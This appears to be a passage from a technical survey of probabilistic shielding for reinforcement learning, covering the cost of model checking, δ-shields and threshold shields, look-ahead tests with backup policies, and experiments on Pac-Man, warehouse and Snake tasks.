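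Balaji and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches a target within n steps with probability 1, even if n is written in binary. A backward search adds at least one state per round until it stops, so it never needs more rounds than the model has states. By contrast, deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1 after *exactly* n steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely.

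Theorists often avoid the issue by fixing the encoding of the horizon. Two papers on partially observable MDPs, in which the agent does not see the state directly, write the horizon in unary: *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026). The second states that, to its authors' knowledge, the complexity of the problem for ordinary partially observable MDPs with a binary horizon is still unknown.

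None of this makes a check slow for a horizon of 20 or 1,000 steps, but it would for a controller that makes 100 decisions per second and has to be safe for a year, which is about 3.15 billion steps. On the million-state MDP, that many passes would take almost four years. In that case, the unbounded formula is worth trying first. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at least the probability of reaching one within a year, so if the unbounded risk is low enough, the bounded risk is too.

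### Small descriptions of large models

The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but engineers usually describe a model with variables and rules, and a tool generates the states. Each on/off variable can double the number of states, so 20 of them can give about a million and 40 about a trillion. This growth, called *state explosion*, makes the running time of the check exponential in the length of the description.

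Additional agents have the same effect. One robot on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 positions. If it has five actions with four possible outcomes each, its model has 2,000 transitions. Three such robots moving at the same time have 100³ = 1 million joint positions, the same number of states as in the earlier example. But they have 125 joint actions with 64 possible outcomes each, so the model has 8 billion transitions instead of 20 million, and a single pass takes 400 times as long. With five robots, the model has 10 billion states and 3.2 × 10¹⁶ transitions.

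The growth in model size caused by counters is easier to overlook. If a requirement limits a robot's total energy use to 1,000 units, the state has to include the energy used so far, and the model may need more than a thousand copies of every original state. The limit adds only a few digits to the description. Haase and Kiefer's exponential upper bound for the budget problem comes from this construction.

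Often the program can reach only a small part of the possible combinations, and the rest need not be stored. Some models also have a structure that makes them easier to shrink, which is how practical shields cope with large state spaces. But no method can avoid the explosion in every case. Balaji and colleagues point out that many problems become exponentially harder when the input is a compact description, such as a circuit, instead of a full list.

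### The cost of linear temporal logic

PCTL's restricted grammar keeps the running time linear in the size of the formula because the program does not need to store how a run reached a state, which it may need to do for an LTL formula.

Suppose a designer wants the probability that a robot eventually visits all of ten rooms, in any order. In LTL the requirement is (F room1) ∧ … ∧ (F room10), which has 19 operators. A program that evaluates it must track which rooms the robot has already visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities for ten rooms and more than a million for 20.

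In general, the program translates the LTL formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run and records the parts of the past that affect whether the formula holds. It then pairs every model state with every automaton state. As Katoen explains, the probability that a run of a chain satisfies the formula equals the probability of reaching certain sets of states in this larger chain. For ten rooms and a million-state model, the combined model can have about a billion states.

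The automaton can grow exponentially with formula size, and the deterministic kind used here grows doubly exponentially for some formulas. More elaborate methods keep the running time singly exponential on Markov chains, but doubly exponential time is unavoidable on MDPs in the worst case.

A PCTL formula with ten separate operators, P≥0.9(F room1), P≥0.9(F room2) and so on, takes only ten computations on the original model, but splitting the requirement this way weakens it, as in the earlier charger example.

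The exponential dependence on formula size tends to matter less than model size, because requirements are short and models are large. The requirement "The robot keeps returning to its charger and never falls" needs an automaton with only a few states, so checking it takes a few times as long as checking a comparable PCTL formula. For both logics, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and state explosion affects both in the same way.

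### Is exact checking too expensive for learning agents?

Goodall and Belardinelli cite the PCTL bound and call exact checking "too big for high-dimensional settings". This is clearly right for their own experiments, where agents play Atari games from the screen. One frame has 210 × 160 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2³³⁶⁰⁰ possible frames. Their method also has to learn how the game behaves, so there is no table of transition probabilities to check. They estimate the risk by sampling runs instead.

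However, the remark does not necessarily apply to all of reinforcement learning. The factors n_max and |Φ| are small in their setting, since the formula is a single bounded "always" and the horizon is short. The only difficulty is the number of states, which depends on how much of the task the safety model has to include. The Pac-Man model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leaves out the coins and has a little over 100,000 states. A model with a million states is still manageable, as the calculation above shows.

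Total running time also depends on how often the program repeats the check. Goodall and Belardinelli check the agent's current policy, which changes throughout training. If the policy picks actions at random, its chain on the million-state MDP can have all 20 million transitions, and a check with n = 20 takes about 0.8 seconds. Repeating it after each of a million policy updates would take about nine days, plus the time to look up the policy's action probabilities in every state. The lowest risk over all policies depends only on the model, so a program can compute it once, before training, and store the results for every state.

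## Turning checked probabilities into a shield

The lowest risk of a state shows how safe an agent can be there, but a shield has to decide about individual actions. One design computes the risk of every action in every state before learning starts and stores the results in a table. Another tests the agent's current policy at each step. The agent keeps control while this policy satisfies a bounded safety formula; otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

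### The risk of an action

The *action risk* of a in s is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a in state s. With a horizon of n steps, n − 1 steps remain after the action, so its risk is an average of the next states' lowest risks:

riskₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′), summed over all s′

Without a step limit, the long-run values x(s′) replace xₙ₋₁(s′). Value iteration already computes these averages just before it takes the minimum over the actions (Pranger, 2025, lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking*), so the program only has to store them.

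For the robot, with no step limit, the lowest risks are 0.02 at start and 0.2 at ledge. The action risks are:

- detour: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02
- shortcut: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- careful: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2
- dash: 0.3

Each number is the risk of an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shortcut has a risk of 0.2 if the robot is careful on the ledge, but 0.3 if it dashes. A learning agent may act less safely, so its actual risk can be higher than the number. But because the numbers don't depend on the agent's policy, they stay valid throughout training.

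*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that works this way. The user supplies a model and a query such as Pmin=?(F≤15 unsafe), and the library stores the resulting risks. The user sets the threshold separately and can change it without running the model checker again. The user also writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the safety model, so the shield can find the right row of the table.

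### The δ-shield

The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues, whose first version dates from 2018, allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest action risk in s

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, so a larger δ means a stricter shield. For any δ above 0, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one.

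| δ | Allowed multiple of the lowest risk | Limit at start | Limit at ledge | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | shortcut, dash |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | shortcut |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.4 | none | none |

With δ = 0.05, the robot can take the shortcut and then dash, with a risk of 0.3. The shortcut and the careful step both have a risk of 0.2, but the shield treats them differently because the shortcut is ten times as risky as the detour, while no action on the ledge is safer than a careful step.

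The safest action in a state always passes the test, so the δ-shield always leaves the agent at least one action. Jansen and colleagues also prove that the shield does not change the lowest achievable risk of any state, since a policy that always picks the safest action remains available. The program can therefore compute which actions to block in each state without considering which actions the shield blocks elsewhere.

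The table stores risks rather than decisions about which actions to block, so δ can change during training. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering it when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. For the robot, lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.5 unblocks the dash, but the shortcut stays blocked until δ falls to 0.1. Heck and colleagues describe δ as hard to tune.

The ratio is too strict when the safest action has no risk. If the robot could wait at start forever, the lowest risk there would be 0, and every δ above 0 would block the detour, so the robot could only wait. Limiting the difference between the two risks instead avoids this. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the robot could still take the detour. Heck and colleagues include this additive version in their experiments.

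Their definition also covers agents that choose actions at random. It applies the test to the average risk of the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot on the ledge dashes with probability 0.4 and moves carefully with probability 0.6. The average risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, and 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192 is below 0.2. The shield with δ = 0.8 therefore allows this mixture, although it blocks the dash on its own.

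### The absolute threshold

An *absolute-threshold shield* allows an action if its risk is at most λ, a number that is the same in every state. This threshold is easier to interpret than δ. With λ = 0.1, the agent can still keep its risk at or below 0.1 after any allowed action, but this alone does not limit the risk of a whole run.

| λ | Allowed at start | Allowed at ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | detour, shortcut | careful |
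| 0.1 | detour | none |
| 0.01 | none | none |

The main weakness of this rule is the empty entries, where the shield allows no action because even the safest one has a risk above λ. With λ = 0.1, a robot that begins at start never reaches such a state, because the shield blocks the only way to the ledge. In other MDPs, though, an agent can get there through allowed actions alone, because an action's risk is an average over its outcomes. Suppose the robot had a third option at start, a climb that leads to the goal with probability 0.75 and to the ledge with probability 0.25. Its risk would be 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the shield would allow it. A robot that took the climb would end up on the ledge one time in four, with no allowed action.

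With a finite horizon, the same thing can happen because the window moves. A danger just outside the window when the agent chose its action may be inside it one step later.

The shield therefore needs a fallback. TempestPy allows only the least risky actions in such a state, which on the ledge means a careful step. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest, so with κ = 0.15 the robot could also dash. The 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues mentions a third possibility, a fixed emergency action such as braking or landing.

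Pranger's slides show the printed table for a small grid with lava along one edge, a horizon of two steps and a threshold of 0.05. The shield restricts the agent only where a mistake would be hard to correct. In the row nearest the lava, the only allowed move is directly away from it, with a risk of 0.0318. One row further back, the agent may move in any direction, even towards the lava, a move with a risk of 0.0273.

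Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible after the current action. The detour then has a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.16, because a robot still at start might next take the shortcut and dash. With λ = 0.1, this rule would forbid every action at start and on the ledge. An action that passes is safe whatever the agent does later, but they warn that the rule may restrict the agent too much and leave states with no allowed action.

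### Too short a horizon

A shield with a finite horizon can make the agent less safe than no shield would. With a horizon of one step, the shortcut has no risk and the detour has a risk of 0.01, so the δ-shield blocks the detour for every δ above 0 and forces the robot onto the ledge.

| Horizon | Detour | Shortcut | Careful | Dash | Blocked with δ = 0.8 | Lowest long-run risk left at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
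| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | detour, dash | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | shortcut, dash | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.0175 | 0.175 | 0.1875 | 0.3 | shortcut, dash | 0.02 |
| no limit | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | shortcut, dash | 0.02 |

Lengthening the horizon by one step corrects the mistake in this example. With the one-step horizon, the lowest risk the robot can achieve is ten times higher than necessary. A more permissive shield, with δ = 0.05, makes matters worse. It still blocks the detour but allows the dash, so the robot's risk can reach 0.3. The proof that a δ-shield preserves the lowest risk does not help here, because the shield preserves the actions that are safest over one step, which are not the safest in the long run.

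An absolute threshold is less harmful. With λ = 0.05 and a horizon of one step, the shield fails to block the shortcut but leaves the detour available.

A very long horizon has the opposite problem. If the robot had to return to start every time it reached the goal, every action at start and on the ledge would lead to an eventual fall with probability 1. The δ-shield would block none of these actions, because they would all be equally risky, and an absolute threshold below 1 would block them all. Jansen and colleagues give this as one reason for using a finite horizon, and another is that errors in the model accumulate over many steps.

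The right horizon depends on how early the agent has to act to avoid a danger. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring states where the agent has to make a decision. The 2025 overview suggests using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of an emergency procedure. Two steps are enough for the robot because it can fall one step after taking the shortcut.

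### Checking the agent's current policy

The second design does not need a risk for each action. In the version by Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), the agent has a task policy trained to collect rewards and a separate backup policy. Before each step, the shield tests whether the task policy satisfies P≥1−Δ(G≤n ¬unsafe) from the current state. If it does, the agent follows the task policy; otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the probability of staying safe from simulated runs of a learned model. On a known MDP, a model checker can compute this probability exactly on the Markov chain induced by the task policy.

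Suppose the robot's task policy is the mixed policy, which chooses detour or shortcut with equal probability and is always careful on the ledge. Let Δ be 0.1. With n = 2, the probability of a fall from start is 0.05625, so the task policy keeps control. From the ledge the probability is 0.15, so the backup policy takes over. The robot's action stays the same, because the safest policy also chooses a careful step there.

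With n = 4, the probability from start is about 0.116, and the test fails there too. This figure averages over two actions with very different risks. If the robot first takes the detour and then follows its mixed policy, it falls within four steps with probability 0.5 × 0.0940625 + 0.01 ≈ 0.057. If it first takes the shortcut, the probability is 0.175. The algorithm of Goodall and Belardinelli therefore begins each simulated run with the action the agent has just proposed. Under this rule, the shield accepts the detour and rejects the shortcut.

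The result still depends on what the agent would do later. Suppose the task policy is "shortcut, dash", and the robot proposes a detour only because it is exploring. The robot's probability of falling within four steps is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.16, so the shield rejects the detour. A good backup policy would then take the detour anyway. The rejection is unnecessary because the shield could allow the detour and intervene when the robot proposes the shortcut.

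No task policy can have a lower risk than the safest policy. With the same horizon and limit, every action that passes the look-ahead test would therefore also pass an absolute threshold on action risks, but an action that passes the threshold could still fail the look-ahead test.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes this dependence by testing the proposed action on the assumption that the backup policy acts from then on. The earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) also simulates one step of the learned policy, then checks that the backup policy can keep the system safe from there. If the backup policy is the safest one possible, RECREG's test computes exactly the action risk. When the transition probabilities are known, RECREG can therefore compute this risk before training, as in the first design.

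### When the policy changes

Learning changes the task policy, which changes the transition probabilities of its Markov chain. A change in one state can affect the result in every state from which the agent can get there before the horizon ends. Suppose the robot with the mixed policy starts to dash on the ledge but behaves as before at start. Its probability of a fall within two steps from start rises from 0.05625 to

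0.25 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.005 = 0.15625

With Δ = 0.1, the robot now fails the test at start, although its policy there is the same. The program has to look up the new action probabilities, rebuild the affected rows of the chain and repeat the n updates. If the policy is a neural network, a single training step can change the action probabilities in every state, so there may be no old results worth keeping. The MDP, the labels and a fixed backup policy do not change.

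A test that follows the backup policy after the first action avoids most of this work, because its results change only when the backup policy changes.

### What the backup policy must be able to do

A backup policy that takes over too late may have no safe action left. For example, with n = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the task policy "shortcut, dash" passes the test at start and fails only on the ledge, where even the best backup policy has a long-run risk of 0.2. With n = 2, the test fails at start, where the backup policy can still choose the detour and keep the risk to 0.02. For the same reason, a car needs a horizon that covers its braking distance.

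The test evaluates only the task policy, not the backup policy. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), Goodall and Belardinelli state that if the test passes, following the task policy is safe with probability at least 1 − Δ, but if it fails, safety depends on a backup policy that has finished learning. Even such a backup policy is not always enough, because on the ledge no policy can keep the two-step risk below 0.15.

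RECREG requires less of the backup policy, which only has to be good enough from the initial states. Suppose the robot's backup policy takes the detour at start but dashes on the ledge, and the shield allows a long-run risk of 0.22. Taking the shortcut and then following this backup policy has a risk of 0.3, so the shield blocks the shortcut. With a careful backup policy, the risk would be 0.2, and the shield would allow it. The worse backup policy makes the shield stricter, but a robot that begins at start never reaches the ledge, where that policy would be dangerous.

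On a known MDP, the backup policy needs no training, because the program can record the safest actions while it computes the lowest risks. When the model is unknown, Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy to minimize violations, ignoring rewards, but they note that an engineer can also write one by hand, such as a rule that brakes the car.

A safe backup policy may prevent the agent from finishing its task. In the 2024 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli describe a simulated robot whose task policy keeps steering towards the goal through an unsafe region, while the backup policy keeps braking. The robot never takes the safe route around the region because neither policy chooses it. They address this by penalizing the task policy for the violations it would cause. The table of action risks is less prone to this problem because the agent can choose any allowed action.

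### Comparing the two designs

The table below compares a stored table of action risks with an exact look-ahead test of the task policy.

| | Stored action risks | Look-ahead test with a backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| What must be known | the safety model and the current state | the safety model, the current state, the task policy's action probabilities and a backup policy |
| When the main computation happens | once, before training | during training, after each change of policy |
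| What forces a new computation | a change in the model, the unsafe states or the horizon | any of these, or a change in the task policy |
| Work for one decision | one table entry per available action | up to n passes over the chain after a policy change, otherwise one stored value |
| What happens after a rejection | the agent chooses another allowed action, or a fallback applies | the backup policy acts |

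For the MDP with a million states and five actions per state, the first design stores five million risks, which take 40 megabytes at 8 bytes each. A decision requires five lookups and a few comparisons. If the threshold never changes, one bit can replace each risk, which shrinks the table to 625 kilobytes.

A look-ahead test over 20 steps takes about 0.8 seconds on the same model, as calculated earlier. This is too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions per second and updates its policy after each one. If the robot updates its policy only between episodes, one computation is enough for a whole episode. The program can also limit the computation to the states the robot can reach within 20 steps, which may be a small part of the model.

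The amount of computation per decision still matters after training, because the agent still needs the shield. In Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 experiments with a two-player version of the game Snake, most policies learned with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies learned without one. However, the task policy no longer changes after training, so the program can run the look-ahead test one last time for every state and proposed action and store the results. The second design then also needs only a table.

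## Building shields for large models

A shield based on action risks needs the risk of every action in every state where the agent may have to choose. A computer can handle a million states, but a model with a few moving agents can have far more, because each agent multiplies the number of joint positions. Jansen and colleagues reduced such models enough to check them exactly. Each reduction relies on an assumption about the task, and the computed risks can be wrong if that assumption is false.

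### Leaving out what affects only the reward

Suppose the robot earned a reward for each of ten parcels it collected. Each parcel is either collected or not, so the full model would have 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 states. Collecting parcels does not change the probability of a fall, so the original four-state model is still enough to compute the risk of each action. The agent learns in the full environment, and the shield looks up risks in the four-state model.

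Omitting features from the safety model works only if they don't affect the danger. If a heavy parcel made the robot more likely to slip, the model would have to record whether the robot was carrying it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest in their 2025 overview that a delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the location of the destination. But the temperature would matter if cold weather drained the battery and the drone was required to land in time.

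In the Pac-Man game of Jansen and colleagues, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch him. The safety model contains only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whose turn it is. A maze with 180 positions and four ghosts gives 5 × 180⁵ states, or about 10¹². Adding a dot to the model would double the number of states. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues put the safety model at about 10¹² states and the full model at 10⁵⁰, which is about 126 doublings. If the ghosts sped up when few dots were left, the safety model would also need the number of remaining dots, though not their positions.

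The safety model also needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves. Jansen and colleagues estimated them by watching each ghost in smaller mazes. They divided each maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as near and to the west, and counted how often the ghost took each exit while Pac-Man was in each zone. If a ghost turned left in 30 of the 40 cases when Pac-Man was near and to the west, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.75. The same estimates apply to any maze, assuming that a ghost reacts to Pac-Man's zone and not to his exact position.

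### Looking only a few steps ahead

With a horizon of n steps, the risk of an action depends only on the states the agent can reach within n steps. On an open grid of a million cells, a robot that moves one cell at a time can reach at most 221 of them in ten steps. The program can therefore build a small model around one decision state, compute the action risks there, store them, and delete the model before moving to the next decision state.

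A δ-shield allows the program to treat each state separately, so several processors can work at the same time without exchanging results. However, the small models around two neighbouring states overlap almost completely, and the program evaluates the shared part twice. A pass over the whole model would evaluate it only once, but Jansen and colleagues accept the repetition because the whole model would not fit into memory.

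A longer horizon lets the shield detect more dangers in time to avoid them, but it also makes each small model larger and slower to check.

### Treating opponents one at a time

Even with a short horizon, the model is too large if there are many other agents. On the open grid, a robot and four opponents that can each reach 221 cells have 221⁵, or about 5 × 10¹¹, possible joint positions. A model of the robot and one opponent has only 221² = 48,841. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk from each opponent separately and combine the results.

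If Pac-Man's risk of being caught is 0.1 from one ghost and 0.2 from another, and the two events are independent, he escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so his combined risk is 0.28.

The calculation is correct if Pac-Man follows a fixed route and the ghosts ignore each other. But each check looks for the route with the lowest risk from one ghost, and these routes can differ, so the calculation can miss the danger of ghosts closing in together. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. He can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so each check may return a risk of 0. The combined risk is then also 0, although he is trapped.

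The program can skip an opponent that is too far away to matter. If Pac-Man and a ghost both move one tile per round, a ghost more than 20 tiles away cannot reach him within ten rounds. This requires only a reliable limit on the opponent's speed.

### The Pac-Man experiment

Jansen and colleagues tested these reductions in four Pac-Man mazes. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught him. The δ-shields had a horizon of ten steps. The model checker Storm computed the risks, often on models with about a million states. If Pac-Man stopped making progress, the shield temporarily allowed riskier actions.

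The simple learning agent based its decisions on the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The table gives average results over 300 training games, and the times are for a single processor core.

| Maze | Ghosts | Checks | Time (seconds) | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
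| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one ghost, the shield took less than ten minutes to compute and raised the win rate from 4 to 84 percent. The largest shield took about five and a half hours, and with it Pac-Man survived longer but won no more games than without it. Since being caught loses 500 points and eating a dot earns 10, an average score of about 340 without any wins means that he ate an average of at least 84 dots per game.

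Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. Ghosts can be on different sides of him while each is still more than ten steps from catching him, so the shield blocks nothing. Once a capture is possible within ten steps, every exit may be about equally risky, and the δ-shield then allows all of them. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, since it can miss a trap even within the horizon.

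The shield helped so much with one ghost partly because the agent could perceive so little. The agent had no information about a ghost several steps away, whereas the shield accounted for everything that could happen in the next ten steps. An agent with a better view of the maze would probably have won more often without a shield, leaving less room for improvement.

### Shielding only the critical places

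Sometimes the danger is concentrated in a few places, and the program needs to compute risks only there. Jansen and colleagues tried this in a simulated warehouse, where a learning agent drives a forklift among others that also fetch packages from the shelves. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area around the exit is crowded because every forklift has to deliver there. They shielded only the crossings closest to the exit. A second version of their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), gives the full results:

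| Shielded crossings | Average score | Share of runs in which the agent delivered everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference. The designer has to know in advance where the danger is, which was easy in this warehouse but may not be elsewhere. The risks computed for the shielded crossings may be too low, because they assume the agent will make safe choices later, but it can take any risk at an unshielded crossing.

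### Computing risks on the way to the next decision

All these shields store the risks before the agent starts. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing them while the agent is moving. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next crossing, so a program can use this time to compute the risk of each direction the robot could take there. The program does not need to analyse crossings that the robot never visits, so the method also works in buildings that are very large or whose layout changes.

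The other agents keep moving while the robot is in the corridor, so the program builds a model that starts at the robot's current position and covers the rest of the corridor plus h further steps. Until the robot reaches the crossing, only the other agents make decisions, and the model includes every combination of moves they might make. For each direction the robot can take at the crossing, the program computes the lowest achievable risk, averaged over the positions the other agents might be in when the robot arrives. Every state includes the number of rounds that have passed, so no run can return to an earlier state and one backward pass through the model is enough to compute these risks.

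The program can improve its risk estimate when it observes what another agent does. Suppose an opponent turns towards the left exit with probability 0.5, and that exit has a risk of 0.2 if the opponent turns towards it and 0 otherwise. The initial estimate is 0.1. Once the program observes the opponent's move, it replaces this estimate with 0.2 or 0. It does not have to repeat the whole calculation, because it has already computed both values.

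The extended 2022 paper by Könighofer and colleagues tests the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake that must not run into the other snake or itself, and has to choose a direction only at crossings. Storm computed the risks on a laptop processor, and the time was measured for 200 computations per setting:

| Horizon after the crossing | Average time | Longest time |
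|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 seconds | minutes |

The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 segments made little difference to the time, although it greatly increases the number of possible game positions. This fits the method, which considers only the positions reachable within the horizon.

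With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. In 100 games after training, the agent trained with the shield won 96, and the agent trained without it won 54.

Könighofer and colleagues compare their times with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for a horizon of ten steps. The games differ, and the six hours cover every decision state in the maze, while an online computation covers only one decision. At half a second per decision, online shielding can process 43,200 decisions in six hours. An agent that trains in a simulator can easily need more than that, and it reaches each new decision almost immediately, so training has to pause while the shield is computed. A stored table may then be faster overall if it fits into memory. Online shielding is better suited to a physical robot that makes a few decisions per minute.

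An agent still needs its shield after training, so the shield computation has to continue. One experiment encouraged reckless play by rewarding the snake for cutting off its opponent. In 1,000 games without a shield, the policy trained without one won 870, and the three policies trained with different shields won between 698 and 776. When all four played with a shield, each won between 906 and 925 games.

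Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on computation time, so an agent may reach the crossing before the result is ready. They recommend the method only where the agent can wait. It is unsuitable for tasks that require a decision at every step, because these leave hardly any time between decisions and make the models much larger.

### Checking a trained policy

An engineer may also want to know how safe a finished policy is, with or without a shield. The tool COOL-MC, described earlier, builds only the part of the chain that the policy can reach, but its original version followed only the policy's most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to policies that pick actions at random. Their program follows every action with a probability above 0, and Storm checks the resulting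 chain.

The method was tested on neural network policies for three small games. In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road; in Crazy Climber, a climber must avoid falling objects; and in Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. The table compares the full check with a check of only the most likely actions and with a check of the whole MDP, which gives the highest probability that any policy can achieve.

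| Probability computed | Most likely actions only | The policy as trained | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

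In Crazy Climber, a climber that always takes the policy's most likely action never collides, but the policy as trained eventually collides with probability 1, because even a rare bad action is enough to cause a collision over an unlimited number of steps. Checking only the most likely actions would have wrongly suggested that the policy was safe.

Limiting the model to reachable states did not make it smaller for these policies, because all three could reach every state of the MDP. This is typical of networks that give every action at least a tiny probability. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, a chain built from only those actions is exact, and in these games it had 4 to 25 times fewer states.

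Almost all the time went into building the chain, which requires running the neural network for every state. For Crazy Climber, building took about 32 milliseconds per state. At that rate, a million states would take almost nine hours, even though Storm could check the finished chain quickly. Apart from its effect on running time, the size of the network does not matter, because the program uses only its outputs. Gross and Spieker's method requires a policy without memory and finite sets of states and actions.

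### Software in 2026

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that computes shields with Storm's algorithms, but users had to write code to read its output table into their own learning programs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that removes this step.

TempestPy works with Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. A "shield factory" computes the shield from the user's model, query and threshold, and a wrapper around the environment applies it. Pre-shields and post-shields have separate wrappers, and the post-shield wrapper replaces forbidden actions with the output of a function that the user chooses. By default, the library uses methods with guaranteed error bounds, so stopping value iteration early cannot make an action look safer than it is.

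Writing the model remains the hardest part. It has to be in the input language of the model checker PRISM, which few reinforcement learning researchers know. For experiments, the paper provides MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model of each world automatically. The model treats any other agents as opponents that always make the worst possible move for the learner, so the shield does not depend on guesses about their behaviour.

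The paper reports two training experiments, with results averaged over five runs each. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction of each tile's slope. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high rewards early in training and only a few falls into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The agent with a shield threshold of 0 quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

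The paper describes Tempest as, to its authors' knowledge, the only available tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments. At least one other library, *Probabilistic Shielding*, also provides a Gymnasium wrapper. It computes upper bounds on the lowest achievable risk and adds a remaining risk allowance to each state, which limits the agent's next action.

TempestPy stores every state and transition of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Its developers plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states by compact formulas or diagrams. Until then, a user with a task as large as the classic Pac-Man maze has to reduce the model before giving it to the library.

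## What blocking single actions guarantees

Under a shield with a threshold of 0.2, the probability that a run ends in an accident can exceed 0.2. An action's risk is the lowest accident probability the agent can still achieve after taking it, but the agent can then take further risks that the shield allows.

### How allowed risks add up

Heck and colleagues use a three-stage MDP to illustrate the problem. The agent chooses between a safe and a risky action in stages 1 and 2, and has only one action in stage 3.

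| Stage | Action | Probability of an accident | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | risky | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | safe | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | risky | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | finish | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No policy can avoid the danger in stage 3, so the lowest risk is 0.1 in every stage. The risky action in stage 1 has an action risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which assumes that the agent takes the safe action in stage 2. The risky action in stage 2 also has an action risk of 0.19. Both are below 0.2, so a shield with that threshold allows both actions. An agent that takes both has an accident with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

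The calculation for stage 2 leaves out the risk that the agent has already taken and survived, although that risk counts towards the risk of the whole run. With ten optional risks before the last stage instead of two, each risky action would still have a risk of 0.19, but an agent that took them all would have an accident with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69.

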